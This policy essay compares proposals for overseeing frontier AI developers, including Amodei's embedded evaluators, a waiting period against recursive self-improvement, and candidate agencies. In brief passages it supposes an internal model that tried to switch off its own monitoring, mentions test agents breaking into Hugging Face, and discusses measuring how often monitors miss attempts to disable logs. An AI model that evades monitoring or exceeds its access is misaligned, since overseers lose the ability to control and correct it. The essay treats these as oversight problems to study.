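At the largest American banks, government examiners work on site all year. They read internal reports, question staff and check whether the bank's own controls work. If they find a weakness, they can issue a formal criticism called a "matter requiring attention", and the bank has to correct it. They also rate the bank on six points, including its capital, its management and its ability to meet sudden withdrawals. A poor rating can prevent the bank from expanding.

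Bank supervisors can also order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth, force changes in management and, in extreme cases, close it. Julie Andersen Hill, the dean of law at the University of Wyoming and a specialist in banking regulation, told CNBC that Amodei's evaluators would have none of these powers, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026). Under the September proposal, the evaluators could investigate and publish their findings, with limited redactions, but the company would decide how to respond.

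Her criticism was right about that version, but in November Amodei added a power for a public agency to block models. Government testers or licensed private ones would examine models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. If the risk was unacceptable, the agency could follow a defined procedure to stop a company from selling the model, using it internally or continuing to train it. HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary that sets out the plan in detail, notes that he names CAISSI as a suitable agency.

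Bank supervision can also fail. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings. Supervisors had access and legal powers but were too slow to use them, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had not acted forcefully enough. Hill added that critics often accuse supervisors of growing too close to the banks, and that large companies can afford constant supervision more easily than small competitors can.

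### What a release test misses

In an ordinary release test, evaluators give questions or tasks to a nearly finished model and study its answers. This can show that the model can write a computer virus. Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at the security company XBOW and has tested unreleased models, told CNBC that to judge the whole system, evaluators may also need to see the instructions around the model, its tools and permissions, the controls on it, and records of what it tried to do.

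Suppose a developer uses a new model internally to maintain its computers, and the model refuses to steal passwords in the release test. The test answers would not show how the model is set up or behaves inside the company, but an evaluator working there might discover that the internal version runs without that safeguard, has an administrator's password, and tried twice last week to switch off its own monitoring.

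The Hugging Face break-in was one such danger, because OpenAI was running the agents in its own test. In an August letter, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, warned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that unreleased models may fall outside existing oversight (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). An embedded evaluator could have asked beforehand how OpenAI had isolated the agents, and could have read their messages during the test. That might have prevented the break-in, though OpenAI's own staff had the same access and did not stop it in time.

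Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific claims. Apollo tests models for scheming and would be a likely candidate for this work. For example, if a developer claimed that its monitoring system caught every attempt to disable the logs, an evaluator could stage 100 attempts and count the misses. Even if it found none, the true miss rate could be almost 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. A very important claim would need many more attempts, and they would have to resemble what a clever model might do.

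Apollo warns that the arrangement may not accomplish much if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight. thezvi welcomes the evaluators' arrival but writes that companies are already withholding some of what an employee would see to protect their intellectual property. Banks have trade secrets too, but their examiners work under laws that compel access and punish leaks, and AI evaluators would probably need similar laws.

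HotAir argues that Anthropic's associates would end up auditing the whole industry, because so many AI safety organisations share funders, staff and personal ties. Much of the article is gossip, but there are few qualified people and many of them do know each other. Hill made the more useful point that evaluators look like an internal compliance department if the company chooses them, limits what they see and can ignore them. A public body could collect fees from all the developers and assign the evaluators itself, so that no evaluator would depend on a single company for work.

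### The waiting period

Amodei would also make companies wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. He suggests "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which the agency could extend substantially. Narrow exceptions would probably let companies use the model for safety and security work. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human help or understanding and the successor does the same. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. It would give people time to study each model before it helped to build the next.

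Anthropic is testing a 14-day version on itself. It has also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026).

Outsiders could not check whether a company was keeping to the waiting period. For example, an engineer might ask the new model to fix a bug in software that the company later uses for training. Someone would have to read the internal records and decide whether that counts as the model improving its successor, so the rule needs embedded evaluators to work.

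A wait of 60 to 90 days is roughly 27% to 40% of IAPS's estimate of the US lead over China. The actual loss would be smaller because researchers could keep working with older models, but the company would have to wait again after each big advance. HotAir cites an index on which a Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores only 0.6 points below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. One index is weak evidence that the lead has gone, but if it had, the waiting period would be much harder to defend. Amodei wants tighter chip controls to preserve the lead and make up for the lost time.

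Under his last principle, an agency would set safety requirements for each level of ability and could block a model that did not meet them, even if no disaster was near. This would avoid the Frontier Act's difficulty with the word "imminent". But Pankit Desai, who runs the security company Sequretek, points out in Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation* that the measures of ability this would need are still being developed. Until they exist, the agency could not enforce the requirements consistently.

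David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, accuses Anthropic of trying to burden its competitors. He says its lobbyists have circulated a draft with a threshold of 10^25 operations, about a hundredth of what today's frontier models take. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took twice that many, so the draft would cover it. Sacks also says the draft counts original and later training together, so a start-up that adjusted a large public model for its own customers might need audits and embedded evaluators. Amodei replies that the rules he supports fall entirely or disproportionately on frontier companies. If Sacks describes the draft correctly, a higher threshold would fit that aim better, and Congress could raise it without giving up the rest of the plan.

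### The candidates compared

The Department of Energy is stronger in security clearances and weapons expertise, but other plans would cover more of companies' internal work or give the government more power to block a model. The ratings below are rough, and the last row shows the kind of commission Congress might create instead of a department.

| Option | Expertise | Clearances | Reach into internal use | Power to block | Independence from the White House | Time to set up |
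|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy (S. 2938) | Strong on weapons, thin on deception | Strong | Materials on request | Only if a developer fails to cooperate | Low | 90 days, without new money |
| Commerce (Frontier Act) | General testing, small staff | Limited, with help from other agencies | Outside review and incident reports | If catastrophe is imminent | Low | Months, and longer to license assessors |
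| Department of AI (Sanders-Casar) | Mostly still to hire | Mostly still to obtain | Needed to enforce a ban | Yes, through the ban | Low | Probably a year or more |
| White House Accord | Outside auditors | Varies | As far as companies allow | None | Private auditors, without legal protection | Already signed |
| Super Intelligence Force | Intelligence and cyber threats | Strong | None of its own | None of its own | Very low | Report due around February 2027 |
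| Amodei's plan | Government or licensed evaluators | Needed for secret work | Strong | Before training, internal use or release | Low if CAISSI decides | Some evaluators already at work; the law would take longer |
| Independent commission | Mostly still to hire | Mostly still to obtain | If Congress grants it | If Congress grants it | Higher, but uncertain | Probably a year or more |

Congress could combine some of these proposals. For example, the Department of Energy could test for nuclear secrets while embedded evaluators watched internal use and Commerce or a commission decided whether to block a model. The agencies would have to share results promptly, or a developer could receive three sets of questions without getting a decision.

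### Can a regulator be independent of the president?

The president can dismiss the Secretaries of Energy and Commerce at will, and could do the same to the head of a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A president could therefore dismiss a Secretary who refused to help release a donor's model or delay a critic's. The danger is real, since Judge Lin found in August that officials had punished Anthropic for its public criticism.

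Congress has traditionally dealt with this by creating commissions. Their members serve fixed terms, usually come from both parties, and can be dismissed only for reasons such as neglect of duty. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court held that President Roosevelt could not remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission merely for disagreeing with him about policy.

The Court has since weakened that protection. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), it ruled that Congress could not shield the single director of a powerful agency from dismissal. It also read *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) as covering only multi-member bodies that do not wield substantial executive power. In May 2025, in *Trump v. Wilcox*, it let President Trump keep two members of federal labour and employment boards out of office while they challenged their dismissal. In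 December 2025 the Court heard *Trump v. Slaughter*, in which the administration asked it to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*. Most of the justices sounded sympathetic.

A commission that could order a company to stop training a model would have substantial executive power, so even the Court's narrow 2020 reading would give its members little protection from dismissal. Congress should design such a commission on the assumption that the president can dismiss its members. The commission also could not easily claim the same independence as the Federal Reserve. The Court's *Wilcox* order treated the Fed as a special case because of its unusual structure and history, which a new AI regulator would not share.

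Independent funding is easier to protect in law. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding, which comes from the Federal Reserve rather than annual votes in Congress. But secure funding did not help the bureau once the person in charge didn't want it. In February 2025 its acting director, chosen by President Trump, told staff to stop most of their work and declined to request the next instalment.

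Bank supervision has also changed with the administration, without any mass dismissal at the Fed. In November 2025 the Fed told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks. It also told them to rely on a bank's own auditors, if those auditors are rated satisfactory, to confirm that the bank has corrected a problem, according to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve Overhauls Its Approach To Supervision*. Banking agencies also lost experienced examiners to job cuts and departures, according to Mondaq's *2025 Wrap-Up Of Supervisory Changes At Federal Banking Agencies*. An AI agency could similarly let a developer's own safety team confirm that the developer has fixed a problem, and outsiders might not notice the change for years.

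Supporters of presidential control argue that voters can remove a president but not a commissioner, and that decisions about a technology with military uses may be too important to leave to unelected officials. A president may also have to act within hours on secret intelligence. These arguments are persuasive for a short emergency suspension but less so for routine tests, where the president has little to add and companies need to know that the same result will bring the same treatment.

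Protecting commissioners from dismissal by the president would not guarantee good judgement either. The president could remove members of the Atomic Energy Commission only for specified failings, yet they approved the reactor near Detroit against their experts' advice because they wanted the industry to grow. An AI commission would need a narrow mission as well as secure terms.

Private evaluators with a legal right to publish might be more independent than a commissioner protected from dismissal. The president could not dismiss them directly, and the public could see if an agency ignored their warnings. The agency could still revoke an evaluator's licence, so the law should require it to give reasons that a court can review. The right to publish would also need exceptions for weapons secrets and unrepaired security flaws, but evaluators should be able to send those findings to Congress in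 full.

### Congress at the end of 2026

Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the Frontier Act in November and a vote in December on a package that included it. But eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new federal laws or serious enforcement, according to Portfolio's summary of the Axios report. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that Amodei's proposals had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

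The Senate had passed none of these plans by the start of December, and its work in those weeks related only loosely to the subject. A committee proposed the spending ceiling for the Genesis Mission in November, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify to the Banking Committee on 3 December amid fears that his company's best chips had reached China. In October, the Banking Committee's senior Democrat had asked regulators to drop their new limits on bank examiners because of the risks from AI, according to Jon Hill (2026) in *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

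Like S. 2938, the Frontier Act and the Sanders-Casar bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes them first. The Super Intelligence Force is due to report about a month later, when Democrats will control Congress and sponsors will be deciding which bills to reintroduce.
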